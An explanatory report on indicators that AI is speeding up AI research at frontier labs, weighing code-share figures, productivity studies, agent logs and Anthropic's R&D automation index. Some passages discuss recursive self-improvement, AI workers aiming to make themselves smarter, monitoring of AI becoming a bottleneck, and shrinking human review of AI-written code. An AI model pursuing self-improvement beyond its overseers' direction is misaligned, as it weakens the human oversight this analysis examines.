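# Indicators of AI accelerating AI research inside frontier labs

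## What it means for AI to speed up AI research

Frontier labs such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind train the most capable AI models, and they now use those models in their own research. Staff give work to coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and correct code over many steps with little human input. They also ask models to suggest experiments and help interpret the results. The amount of work AI does is not a measure of how much faster AI improves, because a lab could have AI write nearly all of its code and still release better models at the same pace as before.

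### Making a frontier model

A frontier model is a very large neural network that a lab produces in a training run. Thousands of specialised chips adjust the network's internal numbers over weeks or months until it predicts text well, and further rounds of training teach it to follow instructions and use tools. Full-scale runs cost so much that a lab can afford only a few, so staff do most research on smaller models, where they test changes and keep the ones that look likely to improve a full-size model.

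*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) divides AI research into finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments (which includes writing the code and gathering the data), running them, and analysing the results. Suppose a researcher suspects that more worked proofs in the training data would make a model better at mathematics. She first has to decide whether to test this idea ahead of a dozen others. Then she writes code to assemble the data and train two small models, one with the extra proofs and one without. To run the experiment, she needs compute (time on the lab's chips), which her colleagues also want, and she has to spread the job over many machines and watch for crashes. Finally, she compares the two models' scores and judges whether the difference is real and whether it would hold in a model a thousand times larger.

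AI can save a researcher time at every stage of an experiment, though not equally. Writing code is the easiest part to hand over. An agent can also monitor the job overnight and draw the graphs in the morning. It can propose hundreds of ideas, but that helps only if someone picks well among them. Computing time is harder to reduce. A job that needs three days of compute takes three days whoever wrote the code, unless the AI finds a way to make the code run faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's account of how it uses its own models, divides the work in much the same way. It says that carrying out experiments now takes almost no human time but still takes compute, and that people keep an advantage in choosing problems and knowing which results to trust.

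### From code to better models

The argument that AI is accelerating AI research has several steps, each involving a different quantity. It holds that AI writes code, so people produce more, which increases research output. The lab then progresses faster, and its models improve faster as a result.

| Link | Quantity | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes code | Code share | The fraction of merged code (code accepted into a company's main codebase after review) attributed to AI |
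| People produce more | Coding speedup | How many times more code a person produces per hour of coding with AI than without it |
| Research output rises | Researcher uplift | How many times more useful research output a person produces with AI than without it, with compute held fixed |
| The lab's progress quickens | Overall research speedup | How many times faster a lab's AI progress runs because of AI, once compute and other limits are counted |
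| Models improve faster | Algorithmic progress | Improvement in methods that lets a model reach the same performance with less compute |

A large number at one link does not guarantee a large number at the next. Suppose AI writes 80 per cent of a lab's code, a share that Anthropic reports having passed. If people write as much as before and AI adds four lines for each of theirs, the lab produces five times as much code. If AI has instead taken over four-fifths of what people used to write, the lab produces the same amount as before. More code also does not always mean more work done, since an agent may write in fifty lines what a careful engineer would write in ten.

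Faster coding speeds up a researcher's overall work by a smaller factor, because coding is only part of the job. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, divides software work into deciding what to build, executing it, and delivering something one can answer for. He estimates that execution is perhaps a third of the total in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote to a machine-learning conference. On that estimate, a person who codes ten times faster can finish thirty hours of work in twenty-one, a speedup of about 1.4 times. Research may divide differently, but the time spent on other tasks still limits the overall gain.

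The speed gain from AI is the time saved on the tasks done, and the value gain is the increase in the worth of all the work done. The value gain can be smaller because people use AI to write code they would otherwise not have written. Say an agent builds a dashboard in half a day that would have taken a researcher five days by hand. The speed gain is tenfold, but the value gain is smaller because the dashboard wasn't worth five days of her time. Anthropic describes its staff doing a good deal of this sort of work, such as building exploratory tools and doing clean-ups that had waited for years. Some of it may be very useful, but it shouldn't be valued as highly as the human labour it would have needed.

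Researcher uplift refers to an individual, while overall research speedup refers to a whole lab. One researcher who designs twice as many experiments may find enough compute to run them, but when everyone does so, experiments have to queue. Human attention is limited too. Anthropic reports that human code review became a bottleneck as more code moved through the company, and that staff now have far more ideas than they have the capacity to pursue. The company cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole. Agents also use compute, which leaves less for experiments.

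In the last link, faster work and faster model improvement can each occur without the other. A lab may work faster without its models improving faster, if the remaining improvements are harder to find. Models may also improve faster for reasons unrelated to AI's help. Chan and colleagues note that when a given score becomes cheaper to reach, the cause could be better algorithms, better data or more training compute. They also note that some methods bring larger gains at larger scale, so a lab that has only bought more chips can seem to have improved its algorithms. Algorithmic progress also leaves out part of what people mean by better models. Reaching a score of 50 per cent on some test could become much cheaper while the best score anyone can reach stays at 75 per cent.

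The early links can also understate AI's effect. If a researcher cancels a month-long experiment because a model correctly predicted it would fail, the research speeds up but the amount of code written does not increase.

### The missing comparison

A gain is AI-attributable if the use of AI caused it, rather than more compute, more staff or new ideas that would have come anyway. Establishing this for a whole lab would require comparing a year of its work with a year of work by the same people, with the same chips and plans but no AI. No lab runs this experiment, since a company competing with rivals is very unlikely to deny AI to half of its researchers. Even if one did, the half without AI would still use tools and datasets that AI had built for the other half, making the comparison unreliable.

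Without an otherwise identical lab that doesn't use AI, we can only estimate AI's effect through imperfect comparisons. We can compare a lab with its own past, but it has since hired people, bought chips and changed what it works on. We can also randomly assign some developers to work with AI and others to work without it. This is a fair test of AI's effect on the tasks in the trial, but those tasks are small pieces of what a lab does, and the trial takes up the time of experts, who are in short supply. The easiest method is to ask researchers how much they would have got done without AI, but this requires them to imagine a way of working that some of them left behind a year or two ago.

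The measured speedup also depends on the baseline. "Without AI" may mean without any model, or with last year's model instead of this year's. The first comparison will usually show a larger speedup, while the second comes closer to measuring how much the newest model has added.

### Who holds the data

Public tests of AI models are open to anyone, but they can't show what a model does for the people who use it inside a lab. Code records, agents' logs and staff surveys can show this, but the labs own them, so outsiders mostly see what the labs choose to publish.

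Labs have a commercial reason to publish figures showing that AI makes their own engineers much faster, because they sell coding agents. Chan and colleagues expect companies to share strong test results freely, for marketing and recruitment, while weak ones "could be omitted or selectively reported". Labs also have safety reasons to publish. Anthropic presents its figures as part of an argument that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development, and invites governments and outside researchers to discuss how. A lab can have both motives, and both favour publishing a striking number. But labs also have reasons to withhold information. Evidence that AI can replace researchers may alarm the public, and details of how a lab divides its compute would help competitors.

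In May 2026, Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor and Narayanan examined the claim with three co-authors in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*. The prompt turned out to be thousands of lines long. Google had not released the prompt, the code or the logs, and had not said exactly what it would count as human help. Such details are usually missing from labs' claims. Kapoor, Narayanan and their co-authors called Google's post "effectively a press release". They still took the experiment as further evidence that agents can work for long periods without getting stuck, but they wanted independent evaluators to do such tests properly. That seems the right attitude to most of the labs' figures, which may well be true but which nobody outside the labs can check.

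### Two expectations

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems designing and building their own more capable successors, but writers differ on how much human help the term allows. Anthropic reserves it for a system that could do the whole job autonomously, and says it has not reached that point. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, defines it more loosely, as models building the next generation with little human intervention. He also reports that OpenAI says its people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. Narayanan points out that the phrase could cover anything from a program that tries thousands of small tweaks and keeps the good ones, which is old technology, to a system that replaces the creativity of the worldwide research community.

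On one view, automated research could feed on itself, as AI improves the software used to build the next AI, which is then better at improving software. Chan and colleagues write that a lab could run as many copies of an automated researcher as its compute allowed, day and night, but that compute limits and the difficulty of fitting AI into real work could dampen the effect. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a February 2026 essay, predicts that each lab's effective workforce will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of it AI, and that "the only objective" of these workers will be to make themselves smarter. Anthropic responds to the objection that people still supply the judgement by arguing that great ideas in AI are rare and come years apart. In between, it says, progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which agents now do well.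 It suggests that research taste, too, may be a skill that models lack at first and later acquire.

Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor hold the other view, which they call AI as Normal Technology. They compare AI to electricity and expect it to transform the economy, but over decades. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) explains that a long causal chain separates a more capable model from any effect on society, and that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. Some of those limits affect AI development itself. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published conversation, Cotra and Narayanan discuss the idea that systems such as self-driving cars have to learn from failures in the real world, and that this experience takes time to collect.

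The two views are partly answers to different questions, one about how fast models improve and the other about how fast the world changes as a result. Narayanan grants that recursive self-improvement is achievable in the lab, and that it could greatly improve whatever a machine can check for itself, such as a model's speed and efficiency. He is more doubtful about creativity, which is hard to train because nobody knows how to test it. Applied to the chain of quantities, his view suggests that code share and coding speedup should climb steeply, since a computer can check whether code runs. Researcher uplift should lag behind them, as researchers put more effort into deciding what is worth doing and checking the machines' work. Faster algorithmic progress would not refute him, because his main prediction is that no milestone in a lab will suddenly transform the economy, and none of the five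 quantities measures economic change.

The self-feeding view depends more on the later links. It requires the overall research speedup to be large and to grow with each generation of models. If AI doubles a lab's pace and the speedup then stays at two, progress is faster but there is no runaway acceleration. If the speedup is two with this model, three with the next and five with the one after, AI progress is feeding on itself, and algorithmic progress should increasingly exceed what extra chips and staff can explain. A speedup that stopped growing would be evidence against the self-feeding view, though weaker evidence than it seems, because labs may also choose to hold back. Kahn quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who expects confidence in monitoring AI systems to become a bottleneck on progress and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common.

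Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 guide presents their framework as valid even if AI comes to improve itself, but they concede in a footnote that the whole thesis is more likely to fail in that case. In the 2026 keynote, Narayanan made this condition part of the main claim, saying that the framework holds "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives and giving recursive self-improvement as his example.

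## How much of the labs' code AI writes

Company leaders often quote the share of their code that AI writes, and at the frontier labs that share is now high. But each lab counts something different, so the percentages are hard to compare and even harder to use as a measure of how much AI speeds up work.

### The published figures

Anthropic gives the most carefully defined figure. In May 2026 its model, Claude, wrote more than 80 per cent of the lines that staff merged into production code, the shared code that runs the company's products and systems. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released a research preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025.

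Anthropic's leaders tend to give a higher number. Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, said on a podcast in May 2026 that Claude wrote "90%-plus" of the company's code, according to Thubron, in *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written by AI*. Anthropic explains in a footnote that its leaders' estimates include scripts and experimental code. If a researcher has Claude write fifty lines to check one result and then deletes them, those lines count towards the leaders' figure but not towards the 80 per cent, which includes only merged code.

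Anthropic has since filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company submits before it first sells shares to the public. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, citing the filing, reports that Claude wrote 90 per cent of contributions to the codebase in September 2026. If a contribution means a merged line, the share that Anthropic does not credit to Claude roughly halved in four months.

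Google's figures cover all new code at the company. AI generated 25 per cent of it in October 2024 and 50 per cent by autumn 2025, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Kanchwala (2026) puts the share at around 30 per cent for 2025 in *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated*. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, announced in April 2026 that the share was 75 per cent, in *Cloud Next ‘26*.

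OpenAI's figure is the vaguest. Greg Brockman, its president, said in spring 2026 that AI was writing roughly 80 per cent of the company's code, and added that it was hard to know what percentage AI was not writing. The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company's code* points out that he could have meant that AI wrote 80 per cent of the lines, or only that it had some part in 80 per cent of the coding. His added remark fits the second meaning better. OpenAI also reports, in *How agents are transforming work*, that its agent Codex produces 99.8 per cent of the output tokens (the fragments of text that models generate) inside the company each week. That figure compares Codex with OpenAI's other AI tools and leaves out everything people type, so it does not measure how much of the code AI writes.

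| Lab | Date | Share | What the lab counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Before February 2025 | Low single digits | Lines merged into production code |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | Over 80% | Lines merged into production code |
| Anthropic | September 2026 | 90% | Contributions to the codebase |
| Google | October 2024 | 25% | New code that AI generates and engineers approve |
| Google | Autumn 2025 | 50% | The same |
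| Google | April 2026 | 75% | The same |
| OpenAI | Spring 2026 | About 80% | "Code", without a definition |

The labs are probably well ahead of the rest of the industry. In a survey by the software company Sonar, 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42 per cent of their code in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). That is much lower than Anthropic's figure, even though Sonar's question was looser than Anthropic's definition.

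### How a company credits a line to AI

A coding agent can log the lines it writes, and a company can later match the log against merged code. A team can also label a whole pull request (a set of proposed changes that colleagues review before merging). Neither method works well when a person and an AI both contribute to the code. An engineer may paste in a function from a chat window, which isn't logged, or rewrite half of a function that an agent wrote. The company then needs a rule for deciding who wrote the result, and Anthropic does not say what its rule is.

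Anthropic expects the 80 per cent figure to understate Claude's share of the code that somebody had to write. Its attribution system misses some of Claude's work, and the lines it doesn't credit to Claude include files generated by other software, which no person wrote either.

Google's count seems to include smaller AI contributions than Anthropic's. In October 2024 Google put its share at 25 per cent, while Anthropic's was still in the low single digits. Anthropic sells coding models, so its engineers are unlikely to have used AI so much less than Google's did. Many AI tools at the time completed lines that engineers had begun to type, or produced snippets for them to paste. Google probably counted these fragments, while Anthropic probably missed most of them. If so, part of the steep rise in Anthropic's share comes from replacing AI help that it couldn't trace with agents that it could.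 Pichai's phrase "AI-generated and approved by engineers" also doesn't specify whether Google counts lines, characters or whole changes.

Outsiders can look for traces of AI in public code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) did this for 224 AI organisations, which merged between 54,000 and 162,000 pull requests each quarter. By the last quarter, it found traceable AI use in 17 per cent of the pull requests. Its detection methods flagged nothing in early 2024, before agents came into use, so they probably raise few false alarms. But unless these organisations write their public code very differently from their private code, the methods must miss most of what AI does. This approach can't confirm or refute a lab's claim that AI writes 80 per cent of its code.

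### Amodei's forecast

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code in three to six months, and might be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve months. He did not say whose code he meant. Six months later he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. Then, in an interview with Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, he called the prediction "absolutely true" within Anthropic and several companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90 per cent of all Anthropic's code, Amodei replied that this was true on many teams but "not uniformly". Journalists mostly reported the "absolutely true" answer.

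Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, checked Amodei's forecast about seven months after he made it. In its post *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, it charitably interpreted the forecast as being about Anthropic alone. It counted merged code of the kind that employees write or might otherwise have written, and excluded one-off scripts and the synthetic data that models produce for training. By that definition, it estimated that AI wrote about 50 per cent of the code on average, and 90 per cent on a minority of teams. It concluded that the forecast had not come true. Counting every useful script would have brought the share closer to 90 per cent, but few people would have understood Amodei that way. The 50 per cent estimate rests partly on private conversations with Anthropic staff, which readers cannot check.

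Redwood Research guessed that a reasonable version of the forecast would come true nine to fifteen months after Amodei made it. Anthropic's count passed 80 per cent by the fourteenth month, and the filing's figure of 90 per cent dates from the eighteenth. Because the count treats generated files as human-written, Claude may have reached 90 per cent somewhat earlier if we include only code that people would otherwise have typed. Amodei was right about where Anthropic was heading, but reaching 90 per cent took about three times as long as the upper end of his range. The forecast was much less accurate for the software profession as a whole.

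The post also asked Anthropic to stop relying on offhand remarks and publish a figure with a definition, which the company did in June 2026.

### Share and volume

Redwood Research doubted that AI writing 90 per cent of the code would mean very much. It guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI lets people easily generate code of little value, which raises AI's share of the code far more than it raises useful output. One reader of the post objected that engineers are responsible for the code they merge, so the gain could be that small only if code quality had collapsed. He would have been surprised if engineers were less than four times as productive.

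The share of code that AI writes doesn't show how much code is written in total. Anthropic also publishes a rough measure of the total, the number of lines each engineer merges per day. That number stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025 when Claude could run code itself, and climbed faster in 2026 as models worked for longer on their own. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

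Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because counting lines measures quantity rather than quality. It adds that it does not reward staff for the number of lines they write, so they have no direct incentive to pad their code. An agent can still write more lines than necessary, however. Staff at a company that sells an agent may also have it write changes they could have made faster by hand, to learn how the product behaves. Other companies push staff more directly to use AI. Jacobs, in *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*, reports that Google ties the use of AI tools to some performance reviews, and that Meta wanted 65 per cent of engineers on certain teams to have AI write more than three-quarters of their committed code.

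If a company produces *v* times as much code as it did in 2024 and credits a share *s* of it to AI, the code it does not credit to AI is (1 − *s*) × *v* times its 2024 total.

| AI's share | Total code per engineer (2024 = 1) | Code not credited to AI (2024 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 | 0.2 |
| 80% | 5 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 8 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 45 | 4.5 |

Engineers each produce eight times as much code as in 2024, and at most 20 per cent of it is not credited to Claude. That uncredited code amounts to up to 1.6 times an engineer's entire 2024 output. If people typed all of that, they would be typing more than they did before agents, while also directing the agents. But Anthropic quotes an employee who had not written any code for about five months, and Redwood Research's reasoning gives no reason to expect more typing either. A better explanation, given in the footnote, is that most of the uncredited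 code is generated files and Claude's own work that the attribution system missed. Agents can also increase the volume of generated files, since a small change to a template may regenerate thousands of lines.

The last row of the table uses figures from the share filing. Mint reports that the average engineer at Anthropic contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. This number may not measure the same thing as the 8 from one quarter earlier, and the increase would be astonishing if it did. An average can be much higher than a typical value if a few engineers each run large numbers of agents, and "contributed" may cover more than "merged". Even if the definitions match, the increase in code doesn't mean that an engineer became 45 times as useful. Anthropic's revenue per employee rose a little under fivefold over the twelve months before the filing, from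 $1.4 million to $6.6 million, though revenue also depends on prices and demand.

### Whether more code means more finished work

Labs support their claims with individual cases. Pichai described a complex code migration (moving software from one system to another) that engineers working with agents finished six times faster than engineers alone could have a year earlier. Anthropic reports that Claude shipped more than 800 fixes in April 2026, which reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and that the engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years. Companies pick their best examples, so these cases show what is possible rather than what usually happens.

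Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, studied ordinary work at OpenAI, which develops Codex in a public repository. Epoch AI asked three AI models how long an experienced engineer would need to make each of 7,524 merged pull requests without AI, and used the median estimate. It then added up the estimated hours per day for each of 41 core contributors. A daily total above 24 hours is more work than an engineer could have done in a day without AI.

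In the second quarter of 2026, 8.2 per cent of the contributors' working days passed that limit, up from 2.0 per cent a year before. The earlier figure is weak because that quarter, the first in the data, contains only 101 working days, about two of them above the limit. The share was around 1 per cent in the second half of 2025 and 5.1 per cent in early 2026, so most of the rise is recent. In the latest quarter, three-quarters of working days still fell below 12 hours.

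Epoch AI treats its estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, since engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently. The estimates are also rough. On the median pull request, the highest of the three was 2.5 times the lowest. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, had found that a similar method came within a factor of two or three of human estimates. But METR's judges could read full records of the agents' work, while Epoch AI's saw only the resulting changes. If the judges overestimate by a factor of two, a day's output estimated at 24 hours of work is really 12 hours of work, which a determined engineer could manage. A constant error should affect the trend less than the level, but the trend would also be unreliable if newer agents write code that looks harder to produce than it was.

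The fullest evidence on how a high share of AI-written code affects output comes from outside the labs. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told staff to use AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests each engineer merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records for 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company was labelling about 90 per cent of its pull requests as AI's work, and the number per active developer had risen 2.09-fold, from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. AI mostly replaced what people had been doing, as pull requests without the label fell to roughly a fifth of the old total. If people had kept making as many of their own as before, a 90 per cent AI share would have meant ten times as many pull requests overall.

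Some of the 2.09 may not be due to AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI with the output of colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months. Their main estimate was 1.46 times, with a small jump on adoption and a larger gain that grew with accumulated use. Two stricter methods gave gains of only about 14 and 18 per cent, and the 18 per cent result could have been chance. The researchers think those methods attribute too much of the gain to the passage of time, because AI use and output rose together across the whole company in early 2026. They also warn that being productive may lead developers to use more AI. With an AI share near 90 per cent, the plausible gain in pull requests ranges from under a fifth to about a doubling. That is much closer to Redwood Research's guess than to its critic's.

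The additional pull requests seem substantive. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the number that added features or fixed bugs rose faster than the total. Developers also worked about one more day a month, which accounts for at most a fifth of the gain. Spending on Claude Code per developer rose about twentyfold in nine months.

Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests as before, but the share that any human reviewed still fell from 89 to 68 per cent. The share with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, while AI reviewers came to cover 84 per cent. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so there was no sudden drop in quality, but that measure would not capture slower damage, such as code that nobody understands well enough to modify. *Comprehension Audits* found a milder pattern in public code. People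 reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests without traces of AI, and the share was typically 8 percentage points lower for those with traces. That gap disappeared once the analysis weighted by contributor.

He and his colleagues regard their company as a favourable case because it put no limit on AI spending, and their results as closer to an upper bound than an industry average. The gains may be larger still at a frontier lab, since adoption raised output by 44 per cent in repositories created since 2022 but only 12 per cent in older ones, and most of the code the younger labs run is recent.

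*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) follows the extra code further towards users. It covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where most of the world's programmers store and share code. It matches each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The multiples below are for developers who adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

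| Measure | Multiple after adopting AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files touched | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Repositories touched | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions for users) | 1.3 |

Agents that work alongside a developer increased lines of code by 741 per cent, to about 8.4 times the previous level, which is similar to the increase Anthropic reports. They increased pull requests by 65 per cent and releases by 20 per cent. These ratios can't be applied directly to Anthropic, because GitHub is full of hobby projects and less active developers gained most. But they show that an eightfold rise in code can come with a very modest rise in finished software.

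Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to the human work that remains at each stage, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. The elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, the inputs must be used in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. At any value below one, adding more of just one input eventually adds almost nothing to output. For example, if code and review mattered equally at the start and had this elasticity, unlimited code with no extra review would raise output by only about 26 per cent.

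The researchers also examined four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. New apps had become more common since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four marketplaces. The additional apps may be poor, or people may take longer to find them, and the data don't show which.

### Research code and product code

App use is an odd measure for a frontier lab because most of its research code never reaches a customer. A tool that only three researchers use may save them a month, but it would appear as a failure in Demirer and colleagues' data, if it appeared at all. The research equivalent of a release is an experiment that someone has finished and understood. None of the labs' figures for the share of code written by AI comes with a count of such experiments.

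The shares don't separate research from other engineering either. Google's 75 per cent covers the whole company, including its search engine and phone operating system, so it could change substantially even if nothing changed at Google DeepMind. Anthropic's 80 per cent combines code for its models with code for its website. Outsiders can interpret this figure best, but it excludes the experimental scripts on which researchers spend much of their time. The looser 90 per cent figure from Anthropic's leaders includes those scripts but has no published method.

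The share of code written by AI was more informative when it was low. A lab where AI wrote 3 per cent of the code could hardly have got a large speedup from AI coding, but at 80 per cent the share no longer rules one out. The share can't rise much further, and large changes may now look small. Going from 90 to 95 per cent would be a small step on a chart, though it would raise the number of AI-written lines from 9 to 19 for every line not written by AI. The volume of code has no upper limit, but it is already 45 times the 2024 level, and it is hard to say what another doubling would mean.

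The share filing makes the newest figures more credible in one respect, because US law holds a company liable for false statements in such a document. But the filing also gives Anthropic a reason to impress investors, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads recursive self-improvement as the core of the business plan the company presents to them. Anthropic could still choose the most flattering of several true figures without making a false statement.

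## Logs of what AI agents do in the labs' research

Code records start when somebody merges a change, so they miss most research work. Coding agents' logs record more: what a person asked for, each step the agent took, when the person stepped in and how long the job lasted. In September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published figures from their internal records, which give outsiders their closest view so far of agents working on the labs' own research.

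### A list of tasks and a scale

Measuring how much of AI research is done by AI requires a list of the tasks involved. Economists who study automation usually take their task lists from O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 American occupations and the tasks in each. The first task in its closest entry to a frontier-lab researcher is analysing problems to find solutions that involve computers, which could describe almost any job at a lab.

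Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) gives a finer list that covers only AI research and development. Its more than sixty tasks fall into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing experiments and systems, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing the results, and communicating them. Epoch AI's staff drew up the list from earlier literature and brainstorming, and split a task whenever AI might automate its parts at very different times. They then rated how far current AI automates each task, on a scale that Anthropic has since adopted.

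| Level | AI's part in the task |
|---|---|
| AL0 | None |
| AL1 | Marginal: handy for looking things up or polishing a text |
| AL2 | Assists: speeds up parts of the task, while a person drives and reviews everything |
| AL3 | Collaborates: does large chunks under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
| AL4 | Leads: does most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves |
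| AL5 | Autonomous: does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

Suppose a training run starts to go wrong overnight. At AL3, a researcher tells an agent which measurements to fetch and which causes to test. The agent does these tasks, but she works out what happened and decides whether to restart from an earlier checkpoint. At AL4, she has only asked the agent to keep the run working properly. The agent notices the problem, traces it to a faulty machine and prepares the restart, which she approves.

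Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective. It also warns that its list of tasks describes how people do AI research today, and that AI systems might make progress in other ways. For example, people write memos to summarise their findings for colleagues, but AI systems may have better ways to share what they know. A lab could then automate all of its research while some tasks on the list stayed at AL0, because nobody did them any more.

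### Anthropic's index

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype of its Anthropic R&D Automation Index. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家 (IT Home), describes how the company built it. Anthropic sampled its internal work records from July 2026, including workplace chat messages on Slack, and extracted about 15,000 tasks in model development. It sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the narrowest level. Claude then investigated how staff carry out these tasks and how much AI contributes, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels.

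Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that, by this measure, Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. At least 64 per cent was therefore at AL3, meaning people still directed it closely.

Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls the result the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. But the index measures who does the work, and a large change in it can accompany a smaller change in speed. Suppose that AI saves nine-tenths of people's time on AL4 tasks, half on AL3 tasks and none on the rest. With shares of 26, 64 and 10 per cent, work that would take a hundred hours without AI takes about 45, a speedup of 2.2 times. If the AL4 tasks had stayed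 at AL3, the same work would take 55 hours, a speedup of 1.8 times. Under these invented but not unreasonable numbers, the rise in AL4's share from almost nothing to 26 per cent makes staff a little under a quarter faster, and ordinary collaboration accounts for most of the time saved.

An outside investigation found a similar pattern. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research and found that most of the acceleration came from people using AI as an assistant. METR also saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

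The rise is steep partly because of the cut-off. A task counts as AI-led only when the judge moves it from AL3 to AL4, so the index may not change at all when Claude goes from doing half the work on a task to doing three-quarters. If many tasks approach the boundary together, steady improvement in the models will move many of them across it within a few months, and the index will rise sharply even though the models are improving no faster than before.

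This makes the index hard to extrapolate. According to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the writer Benjamin Todd extended Anthropic's trend and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. He may be right, but seven months of data on one threshold are weak evidence of when tasks will cross the next one. Anthropic also seems to set the top level, AL5, higher than Epoch AI does. Epoch AI allows a little human involvement at AL5, while Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes Anthropic's AL5 as an AI that finds a problem, decides what to do about it, and builds, tests and deploys the solution with no human involved. Under that definition, a company that required a person to approve every deployment would never reach AL5, however good its models became.

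The 26 per cent also depends on the weight given to each kind of task, which the news reports omit. If all 378 narrow categories counted equally, a rare chore would matter as much as choosing the data for the next model. If tasks were weighted by the hours that staff now spend on them, a task that AI had nearly taken over would almost vanish from the index, because it would use few human hours. The task list dates from July, when agents were already in wide use, so it may include jobs that exist only because of agents, such as checking their work, and omit some that took up people's time in February.

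Anthropic's records probably overstate Claude's contribution, because agents write down everything they do, while researchers can abandon an idea without leaving a record. A separate Claude model grades the investigator's answers, but two Claude models may well share blind spots. People could check for this by rating a few hundred of the tasks themselves without seeing Claude's ratings. Anthropic says it will bring in outside evaluators with access comparable to its own staff's, and they could do this check. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the company thinks other labs could reproduce the index, with third parties validating the results.

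### Hours, tokens and experiments at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published eleven days before Anthropic's index, is mostly about how much the company's research staff use agents. It counts everyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure. The median researcher used agents only modestly at the start of the year, but by mid-August was using more than $600 worth of tokens a day at the prices OpenAI charges its customers. A researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000 worth a day.

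An outside company that paid $600 a day per researcher for agents would presumably think they were worth the money. The figure is weaker evidence of the agents' value at OpenAI, because staff there don't pay the customer price and the company has its own reasons to want its product used heavily.

OpenAI also compares the agents' running time with people's working time. Before June 2026 the agents' total was smaller. By mid-August the research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays, of eight hours each, for every human workday. That is about 25 hours of running time, which one agent can almost supply by working around the clock, though Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, notes that it may sound like three additional researchers for each person. An hour of an agent's time also doesn't equal a fixed amount of a researcher's time, because the agent may write in a minute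 what would take her an afternoon, or spend all night on a mistake she would have noticed at once.

Agent hours are an input to research, like staff and chips, and the count depends heavily on definitions. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August. If they ran day and night, that would be 90,000 eight-hour workdays every day. Even spread over ten thousand people, that is nine workdays per person, about three times OpenAI's figure. The two companies may differ in how they count agents that are waiting for something or that other agents have started, so the ratio is not good evidence that Anthropic had automated three times as much of its research.

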